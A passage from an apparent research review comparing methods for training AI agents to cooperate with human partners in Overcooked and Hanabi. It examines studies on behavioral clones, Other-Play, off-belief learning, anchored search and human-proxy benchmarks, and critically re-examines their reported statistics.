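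But GAMMA also reached 88.3 in the harder kitchen without any human games, by making better use of simulated ones. Adding human data raised its score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by about 5 in the harder kitchen. Liang and colleagues did not test whether these gains were significant, and judging by the published standard errors, the smaller one could easily be due to chance. The combined version's lead over the single-clone agent in the harder kitchen was not significant (p = .43). In the text, Liang and colleagues claim improvements of 60 and 43 percent over the strongest competing methods, but the scores in their table amount to improvements of 20 and 9 percent.

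The study also shows how misleading a human proxy can be. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with a single clone eventually did about as well as the combined version of GAMMA when each was paired with a proxy, but with people it scored 53.5 and the combined version scored 91.1. The proxy was also a clone, so training with a similar clone had prepared the agent for it. This casts some doubt on how large an advantage clone-trained agents had in the 2019 simulations, even though those tests used a separate proxy.

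Scores from games with people do not measure how much each partner contributed. One player complained that the single-clone agent "did everything by himself" and did not notice the onions the player had left on the counter. About half of the participants described themselves as new to *Overcooked*, and their scores rose as they played more rounds. The random order kept this improvement from favoring any one agent.

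More recent work has moved away from human training data. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained a model like GAMMA's only on simulated partners and searched it for partners the agent did poorly with. In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored higher than one trained with a human clone in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter.

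The p-values in these two studies warrant caution. The smallest is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in Liang and colleagues' study and below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ in Chaudhary and colleagues'. Studies with 80 and 40 people, each of whom played one round with each agent, could hardly produce p-values this small unless the tests treated many observations from the same game as independent. The large score differences are probably real, but the small ones are less certain than they appear.

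By 2026, Zhang and colleagues used Carroll's human games only to build proxies for testing. They trained their own agent with varied simulated partners in varied kitchens, and it outscored five other methods when 73 people played with them in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. None of the agents in that study had trained with a human clone, so the comparison does not show how much human data would have helped.

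## Agents trained for human partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent with a crude model of a human player, which may have helped mainly because the model was less predictable than a self-play agent. If so, a designer could get the same benefit without human data. This is the main objection to anchoring in cooperative games, and to using human data more generally. A person needs a partner that can cope with whatever the person does and doesn't rely on private signals. An agent might learn to cope by practicing with many different programs, and a training method might prevent private signals by making them fail.

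### Partners with different habits and skills

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, the best-known method based on varied partners. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play in Overcooked, changing only the random seed. Training them separately meant they could develop different habits, such as circling the kitchen clockwise or counterclockwise. The researchers kept three copies of each agent, one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. This produced 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert, from only 32 training runs.

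They then froze the partners and trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them. Because the partners no longer learned, the new agent had to do all the adapting. Its network keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can respond to how a partner is playing.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the early and half-trained copies. They also tried varying the partners' networks instead. The table gives average deliveries per game.

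| Test partner | Full method | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Variety in the partners' skill mattered more than the number of partners. With only four self-play agents and their earlier copies, the method produced 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, far more than with 32 experts. This supports the suspicion that Carroll's clone was useful partly because it was slow and made mistakes. It also gives reason for caution about games like Hanabi, where competent players can fail together because they use different conventions.

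Strouse and colleagues next recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens and, after every second game, compared the last two partners. People delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047).

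The clone-trained rival was based on very little human data. The researchers recorded five games per kitchen and used half for the training partner and half for the human proxy, so each clone learned from about two and a half games. Carroll's clones had learned from six to nine games. In an appendix, Strouse and colleagues give the totals as 12,000 steps per kitchen for their clones and 18,000 for Carroll's. But five games of 1,200 steps make 12,000 steps across both players before the data is split, so each clone probably learned from only about 6,000.

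"Collaborating with Humans without Human Data" reports that its behavioral clones performed comparably to Carroll's, but the agents trained with those clones may not have matched Carroll's agents. In kitchens with two pots, its clone-trained agent strongly favored one pot, whereas Carroll's had used both. People and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots almost equally.

The study therefore shows that training with varied simulated partners can beat training with a clone of human play, but the clone learned from only two or three games per kitchen, so this was a weak test of human data. Liang and colleagues later found the opposite in both of their kitchens, where their agent trained with a single human clone scored at least twice as much with people as Fictitious Co-Play did. Their clone probably had more training data, since Zhang and colleagues, who reused Liang and colleagues'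 data processing, list 13 training games for Counter Circuit. Differences in how the 2021 study and Liang and colleagues implemented the methods could also explain the reversal. The 2021 result does not establish that varied partners are better than human data in general.

### Other-Play

A training method can also target arbitrary conventions directly. Hu and colleagues illustrate their method, Other-Play, with a variant of their ten-lever game. Nine levers still give 1 point if both players choose the same one, but the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because an agent can always agree with its own copy. Two strangers who each choose one of the nine match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11 points. They would score much higher by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both single out without having met.

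Other-Play leads agents to this choice by relabeling the game during training:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of swapping labels that leave the game itself unchanged. Here, these are all the ways of rearranging the nine identical levers.
2. At the start of each training game, each copy of the agent gets its own random relabeling.
3. The copies play, and the agent learns from the result as it would in ordinary self-play.

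When the levers are relabeled, an agent that always picks "lever 3" usually pulls a different lever from its copy. Relabeling never affects the 0.9 lever, so an agent that always chooses it will match its copy every time.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the five colors. If one copy hints "red", the other may see "blue", so a private code in which red means "play your newest card" fails, while a rule that applies to every color still works. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another method. The proof assumes that the designers have no shared labels. It does not cover play with people, who share labels and have not trained this way.

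Relabeling raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Giving agents the extra task of predicting whether each of their cards was playable raised the score to 17.65 without relabeling. Agents trained with both reached 22.07.

The 20 board game club members who averaged 9.15 with a self-play agent averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85 percent with the self-play agent. Two players used each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004). The agents came from different training setups, so relabeling may not account for the whole difference.

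Shuffling colors also doesn't remove some arbitrary conventions. One of the agents learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works equally well after every shuffle, but a person would have no way of guessing it.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more thorough remedy that does not need a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, but plans as if both of them will play well from now on. When the partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green but infers nothing from the partner's choice of hint, so the two cannot develop a private code.

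The paper demonstrates this with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob cannot. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or quit for half a point. Both players receive the same total.

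Self-play agents use the light as a signal. Turning it on might mean "cat", and a pair that trained together earns 10 points every time. But when two separately trained agents are paired, their codes are opposite about half the time, and they then lose 10 points.

With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess is then worth zero on average, so Bob would rather quit for half a point. Alice can anticipate this. Using the light would earn half a point, ending the game would earn 1, and removing the barrier would earn 5 because Bob would then guess correctly. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair of separately trained agents scores 5.

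The assumption about future moves matters as much as the one about past moves. If Alice expected Bob to act at random even after seeing the pet, giving up points to remove the barrier would be a waste, and Alice would end the game for 1 point. Training a best response to a random player gives this result.

Hu and colleagues prove that there is only one solution for a given assumption about past moves and a fixed small amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent, apart from training error. In Hanabi, they trained a second network to guess the agent's hidden cards as if all earlier moves had been random. The agent learned by repeatedly drawing a possible hand from this network and simulating what would happen next.

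Ignoring the reasons behind a partner's moves discards useful information, so the researchers repeated the process. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, level 3 does the same with level 2, and so on. For example, level 1 agents sometimes give a card's color before its rank because this is more likely to show that the card is playable. Level 2 agents learn to infer from that order that the card is playable. Conventions return, but each develops from sensible behavior at the level below.

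To test the agents, the researchers cloned human play from 240,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena. The table gives average scores out of 25. The self-play agents came from the earlier study and used different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
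| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play and level 1 did about equally well in cross-play, but level 1 scored 5 points more with the clone. How well agents trained by the same method play together is therefore a poor guide to how well they will play with partners who play like people. Most Other-Play agents used rank hints to mean "play this card", whereas people use both color and rank hints.

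Other-Play scored 8.55 points with the clone and 15.75 in the earlier test with people. These results don't contradict each other, because a team that lost all its lives scored zero in the clone test but kept its points in the earlier one.

Level 1 uses no conventions, so its score shows how well an agent can play using literal information alone. Most of the improvement with the clone after level 1 came at level 2. At level 4, the agent and the clone still scored 4 points less than the 21.01 that two clones scored together. The agent is far stronger than the clone when each plays with a copy of itself, so the shortfall probably comes from human conventions that off-belief learning did not find. Dizdarević and colleagues later ranked both methods in their Hanabi challenge, alongside methods that use human data.

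### Varied kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but varied the environment, whereas both Hanabi methods change how an agent treats its partner. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorize a sequence of moves that fits its copy's. If the kitchen changes every game, the agent has to learn something more general, such as how to fetch an onion without blocking the other cook.

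They first tried this in a game where two agents on a small grid must go to different goal squares. Self-play agents that always started from the same positions learned fixed roles, with one going up and the other down, and often clashed with unfamiliar partners. They trained other agents with random starting positions and goals, excluding the original arrangement. When tested in that arrangement with unfamiliar partners, these agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect adaptation.

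The method did worse when a second pair of goal squares gave the agents four ways to coordinate instead of two. Its score fell by more than half, to 0.404, although Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored only 0.251, so varied surroundings still helped but did not reliably remove the need to agree on a convention.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and rearranges the pots, ingredients and serving counters. They excluded the standard arrangements from training to use them as tests, but the agents had trained among the same walls, so the test kitchens were partly familiar.

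Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Agents trained across many kitchens scored higher with these people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did (p < .001), even though the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the test kitchen. Agents trained in the test kitchen with Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T) scored highest. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions.

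E3T's success helps answer the question Carroll's study left open. Its practice partner is erratic but was not trained on human data, and an agent trained with that partner can evidently work well with people in this game. However, the E3T study did not include an agent trained with a human clone, so it does not show whether such an agent would have done better.

Jha and colleagues tried varying partners as well as kitchens by adding E3T's random partner to their method. The average score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens dropped from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspected that the agent needed a larger network and more training to handle both kinds of variation at once.

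Zhang and colleagues later made the combination work. They trained partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of six of them. They then trained a new agent with these 18 partners in changing kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do. Its scores with unfamiliar partners were clearly lower without this task.

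The agent had the highest average score with human proxies across the five standard kitchens, even though, unlike most of the others, it had not trained in those exact kitchens. It also scored highest with people, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents.

The agent's behavior suggests that it adapts during a game. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion, and the nearer pot needs two onions while the farther pot needs one. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last onion, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and for human partners these estimates loosely matched the experience they reported.

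### High scores and unpopular partners

People may not want to play again with an agent that scores well. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. According to OpenGov Asia, the 29 participants were not told which agent they were playing with. Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in score, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

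With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest difference in score. The difference in preference was much clearer, and it weakens the case that avoiding color codes is enough to make an agent understandable. Hu and colleagues had thought their agent's hints were easy to follow, though unusual for experienced players.

SmartBot did not learn from human games either, so the result does not show that people prefer agents trained on human data. But a person wrote its rules, which also gave it human knowledge about how to play.

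*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a later study with 241 people, reports more favorable results for learning without human data. People rated off-belief agents among the best, although they again rated Other-Play low. The game score only weakly predicted which agents people preferred.

Jha and colleagues found the same gap between scores and human ratings in Overcooked. People rated the agents trained across many kitchens above E3T, even though E3T scored higher. These agents collided with people less often and seemed to move out of the way more readily, which may have reduced their deliveries.

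Human data can also make people like an agent more without improving the score. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as much soup with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from the jointly trained population, but preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003). It may have learned something about being a tolerable partner from as little as two and a half games of human data per kitchen.

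### Conventions that the rules cannot settle

The objection to human data is well supported in Overcooked. An agent can learn to handle slow, erratic or unfamiliar partners without it, and recent agents do this in kitchens they have not trained in. Most of the game's conventions concern who goes where, and a partner reveals theirs within a few steps. An agent that has practiced with both clockwise and counterclockwise partners can see which way a person is circling and do the same.

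In Hanabi, the objection is only partly right. Off-belief learning removes the private codes that make self-play agents bad partners, and an agent can play fairly well using only the literal information in hints. But people also use their own conventions, and an agent that doesn't know them seems to lose several points.

A method that works from the rules alone cannot discover some human conventions, such as which side of the road people in a particular country drive on. If a traffic simulation works equally well in mirror image, its rules favor neither side. The method can choose a side at random, look for an option that avoids the choice, as Other-Play does with the 0.9 lever, or wait to see what others do.

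In a game where two players simultaneously choose A or B and score only if they match, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and may settle on either letter. Hu and colleagues point out that the designer can make the solution unique by having the players choose in turn, with the second unable to see the first choice. But if the method starts by assuming random play, the unique solution is for both players to choose A or B with equal probability, so they match only half the time.

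A designer can supply a human convention without recording human behavior. In a driving simulator such as GIGAFLOW, agents learn by self-play without human driving data, but the maps can give each lane a direction. The agents then learn from the map which side of the road to drive on.

Practicing with varied partners also works when there are only a few possible conventions and a mistake does little harm. An agent that has trained in both left-hand and right-hand traffic needs to see only a few cars to know which it is in. Language has far too many possible conventions for this, and no realistic number of simulated partners would happen to include one that uses English. Even the game in which Lerer and Peysakhovich used 20 symbols to name three landmarks had 6,840 possible codes, and a population of 96 partners could represent only a small fraction of them.

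People also coordinate using shared background knowledge that the rules leave out. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same famous landmark, a choice game theorists call a focal point. Other-Play and off-belief learning exclude focal points by design, since both assume that players cannot rely on labels. If there were ten identical levers in a row, two people might well both pull the first, but an agent trained by either method would have no reason to prefer it.

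The rules may also not match what people want. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward does not reflect how people approach a task, their method may produce a poor partner, as would any other method without human data. For example, the Overcooked player wanted only tomato soup, but onion soup also earned points, so nothing in training had taught the agent to leave the onions out.

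## Hanabi: anchored agents with human partners and human-like proxies

Off-belief learning seems to miss some of the conventions that people use in Hanabi. Records of human games contain those conventions but also mistakes, and a policy cloned from them adds its own errors, so a designer has to decide how much to trust that policy.

### A best response that fits its partner too well

Hu and colleagues compared their piKL3 with the method Carroll's group had used in Overcooked. For this baseline, they trained an unanchored best response to a clone of human play. The clone learned from about 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, not filtered by skill. Those games averaged 15.88 points. The clone scored higher, averaging 19.72 with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its most probable action.

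The best response averaged 23.19 points with this clone. That is suspiciously high, even though a good player can lift a weaker partner's score. The anchored agent that the researchers trained for piKL3 scored about the same, 23.0 to 23.3, with much better partners, which averaged about 22 to 23 points with copies of themselves.

Part of the 23.19 may therefore come from actions that work only on the clone. Suppose the agent repeats a hint about cards whose rank its partner already knows. People rarely waste a token like this, so the clone has few examples to learn from and might respond by playing its oldest card. If the agent discovers this response, it will learn to repeat a hint whenever the clone's oldest card is playable. A human partner might conclude that the agent is playing nonsense.

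Such tricks and real conventions both raise the training score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. Training with a mediocre clone also gives the agent little practice with good players. If the clone usually fails to respond correctly to subtle hints, the agent learns not to give them.

### How piKL3 builds a partner

PiKL3 addresses these problems in three steps, each of which uses an anchor.

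The researchers first built better human models. They had two copies of the clone play Hanabi with anchored search, which simulates about 10,000 continuations before each move. Each player's anchor strength varied from game to game around 1, 2, 5 or 10, so some players stayed close to the clone and others corrected more of its mistakes. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way on 500 graphics processors over 42 hours. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the anchor strength as an extra input, so one network can play at several levels of skill.

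The model averaged 21.81 points in self-play at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1, a narrow range for a model meant to cover players of diverse skill. Even at its weakest setting, it scores 2 points more than the clone and about 6 points more than the average game in the data, so an agent that trains with it never practices with a beginner-level partner.

In the next step, the agent that will play with people learns by anchored Q-learning, with the new model as its partner. The partner's skill setting changes at random from game to game. The agent is still anchored to the original clone, but weakly (λ = 0.1), which discourages odd actions that earn slightly more with its training partner. Hu and colleagues note that repeating the first step many times with a small λ would produce the same policy, so the Q-learning step mainly saves computing power.

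Finally, the agent searches during play, with 5,000 simulated continuations per move and λ = 2. This search is anchored to the agent's own trained policy, not the human clone. It is meant to catch serious blunders in situations that did not come up in training, where the agent's network may respond badly. A blunder usually loses enough points within a few simulated moves to outweigh even a strong anchor, while smaller differences in points leave the agent's choice unchanged.

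### Games with strangers

To test the agents, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through Reddit, Facebook, Twitter, the Board Game Arena forum and two Discord channels for enthusiasts. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players had random usernames and could not chat, and the programs paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were programs. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

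| Players (number) | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both programs were better partners for strangers than human experts were. Both had higher average scores, but the standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so piKL3's 2.6-point lead could still be due to chance. The plain best response scored far lower with these people than the 23.19 it scored with the clone. Some of that drop must come from weaker players, so it does not show how much the agent had relied on the clone's quirks.

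The difference between the two programs is not significant either. PiKL3's teams scored 25 more points in total over 56 games, and the two newcomers accounted for 20 of those points. Among beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response had a slightly higher average. PiKL3 did better with experts, as one would expect of an agent whose training partners all played well, but 14 games are too few to confirm a difference.

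Human experts were excellent partners for other experts and poor ones for beginners. Experts learn a few well-known sets of conventions from forums and discussion channels, and can quickly tell which set a partner is using. These habits can be harmful with a beginner, because the expert reads unintended meanings into the beginner's hints. The programs had learned from Board Game Arena, where players are more varied and few are experts. This probably helped the programs with ordinary players and put them at a disadvantage with experts.

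### Repeated games with experts

A second experiment tested whether piKL3 was a better partner for strong players than the plain best response. Experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points in 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 points in 111 games with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum of 25 in 31.9 percent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 percent with the plain best response (p = 0.058).

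These results are weaker than their p-values imply, though Hu and colleagues call them strongly suggestive. The published standard errors reproduce those p-values only with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that piKL3 is the worse partner. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The games are also not independent, because the same experts played many of them. Unlike the players in the first experiment, the experts knew which program they were playing with.

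A one-point difference would matter if real, because points become harder to gain near the maximum. The researchers say that improving a self-taught agent from 20 to 21 points takes about as much training as reaching 20.

Even a clear win for piKL3 would not have shown that its anchor was responsible, because the two programs differ in three ways: their training partner, whether an anchor restrained their learning, and whether they search during play. Search alone might have improved the plain best response just as much. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test these differences separately with people, and they left out agents trained without human data.

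### Proxies in place of people

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues avoids the cost of recruiting people by testing agents with human proxies. The organizers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games per setting. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts moves in human games it has not seen.

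The organizers made the proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They trained a clone on these games, started self-play from it and penalized the agent for diverging from it. The two proxies for the two-player game had anchor strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, where 1 would mean pure imitation.

Anchored self-play raised the first proxy's average score when paired with itself from about 19.6 to 22.55 points, and the second's from about 19.0 to 22.97. Nearly all of the gain came from losing far fewer games outright. The clones scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of their games, and the proxies in 0.1 percent or less. Excluding those zeros, the second clone already averaged about 23 points, the same as the proxy trained from it.

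The clones may have been fragile because they learned only from successful games. The lowest score in their two-player training data is 1, which implies that none of those games ended with the loss of all three lives. A clone in an unusual position therefore has few examples to imitate, while self-play gives it practice in recovering. The effect was larger with three players, where the clones scored zero in about 70 percent of games and anchored self-play added 14 to 16 points.

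The proxies became slightly less human-like by the most direct measure, move prediction. They predicted 63 percent of moves in unseen two-player games, 3 percentage points below the clone for one proxy and 8 points below for the other. Anchored search in chess and Go had improved both strength and prediction, but here the designers gave up some predictive accuracy to get a partner whose play does not collapse.

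Dizdarević and colleagues also measured how much the proxies knew about the cards they played and how often they gave a hint when they could. Both averages were nearly the same as in the human games, but agents with different conventions could have the same averages. In one game reviewed move by move, the proxies followed the written conventions of the hanab.live community in 88 percent of their moves, and many of their errors looked like confusion between two conventions. The researchers left games between proxies and people to future work.

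### How strong the anchor should be

In an appendix to the challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues varied only the anchor strength. They trained eight two-player agents from the same clone and tested each in 5,000 self-play games.

| Anchor strength (λ) | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
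| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

The clone predicted 67.4 percent of moves. Agents that started from human play but trained without an anchor predicted half as many, so seeding alone did little to preserve human conventions. Agents trained without an anchor, or with λ = 0.01, scored higher in self-play than the clone did, but scored poorly when paired with it. At λ = 0.08 and above, most agents scored higher with the clone than two clones scored together.

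Too weak an anchor also lowered scores. When agents played with copies of themselves, their average score peaked at 23.42 at λ = 0.13, and perfect games were most frequent at λ = 0.20. Below those values, the agents became both less human-like and less successful. Hanabi agents trained from scratch can average more than 24 points in self-play, so the poor result at λ = 0 reflects these training settings rather than a limit on unanchored play. As in StarCraft II, a penalty seems to help an agent build on its human starting point instead of discarding it.

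Above λ = 0.20, designers do face a trade-off. Raising λ from 0.20 to 0.70 improved prediction by 3.4 percentage points but cut perfect games from 36 to 23 percent and brought back some of the clone's total failures. A designer who wants a partner would probably stop near 0.2, while one who needs an accurate model of human moves might go higher. But the clone in the pairing test was also the anchor, so the best setting for human partners could be different.

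### How much human data a partner needs

Entrants may use 1,858 of the two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their baselines on 1,000 of these and used the other 858 to choose among training runs. The table gives the average score with the two proxies. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on unseen human moves, so lower is better.

| Agent | Human games available | Score with proxies | Prediction error |
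|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| The proxies themselves | All | 22.76 | 0.54 |

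With a small dataset of a thousand games, the best agent used off-belief learning and no human data. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset beat that agent by 1.5 points and nearly matched the proxies. A thousand games were therefore too few for these methods to improve on off-belief learning in Hanabi. The leaderboard has no entry between the two dataset sizes, so the number of games needed could be a few thousand or many tens of thousands.

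The small clone's median score with the proxies was zero. It predicted 46 percent of human moves, compared with 67 percent for a clone trained on the full dataset. A Hanabi game lasts about 65 moves, and a few wrong ones can use up all three lives, so a partner that often guesses wrong loses most games.

Such a clone does more damage as an anchor than as a training partner. The best-response agent first learned to play well by self-play and then adapted to the clone, so it could pick up some conventions without copying the clone's errors. Training penalized the anchored agent whenever it departed from the clone, even when the clone was wrong. The comparison is not exact, because the two agents used different network designs. In the three-player game, though, anchored self-play scored higher, with 14.03 points against 11.89 for the best response.

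Predicting people well and playing well with them were also quite separate skills. Among the agents limited to 1,858 games, the small clone had the lowest prediction error but the worst score. The best-response agent was one of the worst predictors but the second-best partner. An agent can understand human hints without giving the hints a human would give.

Fictitious Co-Play trained with 144 partners (36 self-play agents, each at four stages of training) but scored far below off-belief learning. Partners of varied skill can lack the conventions that people use in Hanabi, even though training with such partners had been enough in Overcooked.

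The best response with all the data scored 22.59 points with the proxies and would probably score no higher with people. Its training partner and the proxies learned from the same games, as in the Overcooked simulations that had favored clone-trained agents. Off-belief learning does not benefit from this overlap, so the best response's 1.5-point advantage over it may shrink or vanish with real players.

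### What the proxies may leave out

Players on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, a system that the community publishes and teaches. One rule, for example, identifies which card a hint is about when the hint touches several. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine and adapt these conventions, so their styles vary. But the proxies still represent people who have studied the same system, and a group of friends or the beginners in piKL3's first experiment could play quite differently.

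*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examined the games that the challenge released. They average about 23.4 points, with a minimum of 13, and none ended in lost lives. A wider sample of 425 games from the same website averages 18.5. An agent that does well with proxies built from such successful games may not have learned to cope with ordinary players' failures.

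Their study also measures players' use of conventions. For each card played, the researchers calculate the chance that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If players succeed more often than this calculation predicts, they are probably using conventions. Averaged over all plays, the failure rate in the wider human sample was 26.2 percentage points lower than predicted. For off-belief agents, the difference grew from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

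People and level 5 agents share the most common convention, that a color hint means the card is playable. When level 5 agents played a card right after such a hint, the hint's literal meaning implied a 41 percent chance of failure, but they failed less than 1 percent of the time. Human players beat the prediction by nearly the same margin. Off-belief learning found this convention without training on human games, which helps explain its high place on the leaderboard.

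The agents lacked a family of conventions in which a hint about one card signals the partner to play a different one. In the best-known example, the finesse, a hint that would make no sense by itself implies that the partner holds the missing card in an agreed position. The human sample contained 193 plays of an unhinted card right after a color hint about another card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 70 percent of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6 percent did. Level 5 agents hardly ever made such plays.

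Plays that followed a hint about another card made up about 4 percent of human plays in the wider sample and 2 percent in the challenge's games. A partner who never makes such plays may lose only a few points. But Fukushima and Puphal also report that clones of human play keep the conventions people share with off-belief agents and lose the specifically human ones. They could not examine the challenge's proxies, which are not public. If the proxies also lack the specifically human conventions, the benchmark does not show one of the main differences between off-belief agents and experienced players.

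### Written conventions as an anchor

The H-Group conventions are written down, so an agent might learn them by reading instead of from recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with the language model DeepSeek-R1, asking it to choose each move based on a description of the game. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the conventions. In the three-player game it averaged 14.62, slightly more than any baseline limited to the small dataset. Each average comes from only 100 games.

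Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write a complete Hanabi-playing program instead of choosing moves one at a time. Each model had two hours without internet access to write the program, test it in self-play and revise it. Some models also received the first level of the H-Group conventions.

The researchers then used the best of these programs as anchors. They trained a neural network by self-play and added a penalty, with λ = 0.2, for giving low probability to the move the program would make. Since the program always picks a single move, this penalty equals KL(anchor‖policy). The anchor comes from a written description of how people play, not from recorded games.

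The table includes a second test partner, the Will-Hanabi bot, which community members programmed to follow the same conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are language models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agent | With itself | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 24.48 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
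| Fable's program, without conventions | 20.55 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's program, with conventions | 21.81 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra's program, with conventions | 21.53 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Self-play anchored to Fable's program | 24.31 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Self-play anchored to Astra's program | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows were trained with the same self-play method, so comparing them comes close to isolating the anchor's effect. Anchoring to Astra's program lowered the agent's score with itself by 0.2 points, but raised its score by 10 points with the proxies and by more than 17 with the bot. The anchored agent also outscored Astra's program with every partner. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks what a long series of hints implies, whereas a neural network can learn to track this from billions of moves of practice.

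These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 leaderboard. Off-belief learning scored 19.70 here and 21.04 on the leaderboard, while the proxies paired with themselves scored 23.80 here and 22.76 on the leaderboard. Within the new results, however, the anchored agents beat off-belief learning with both partners.

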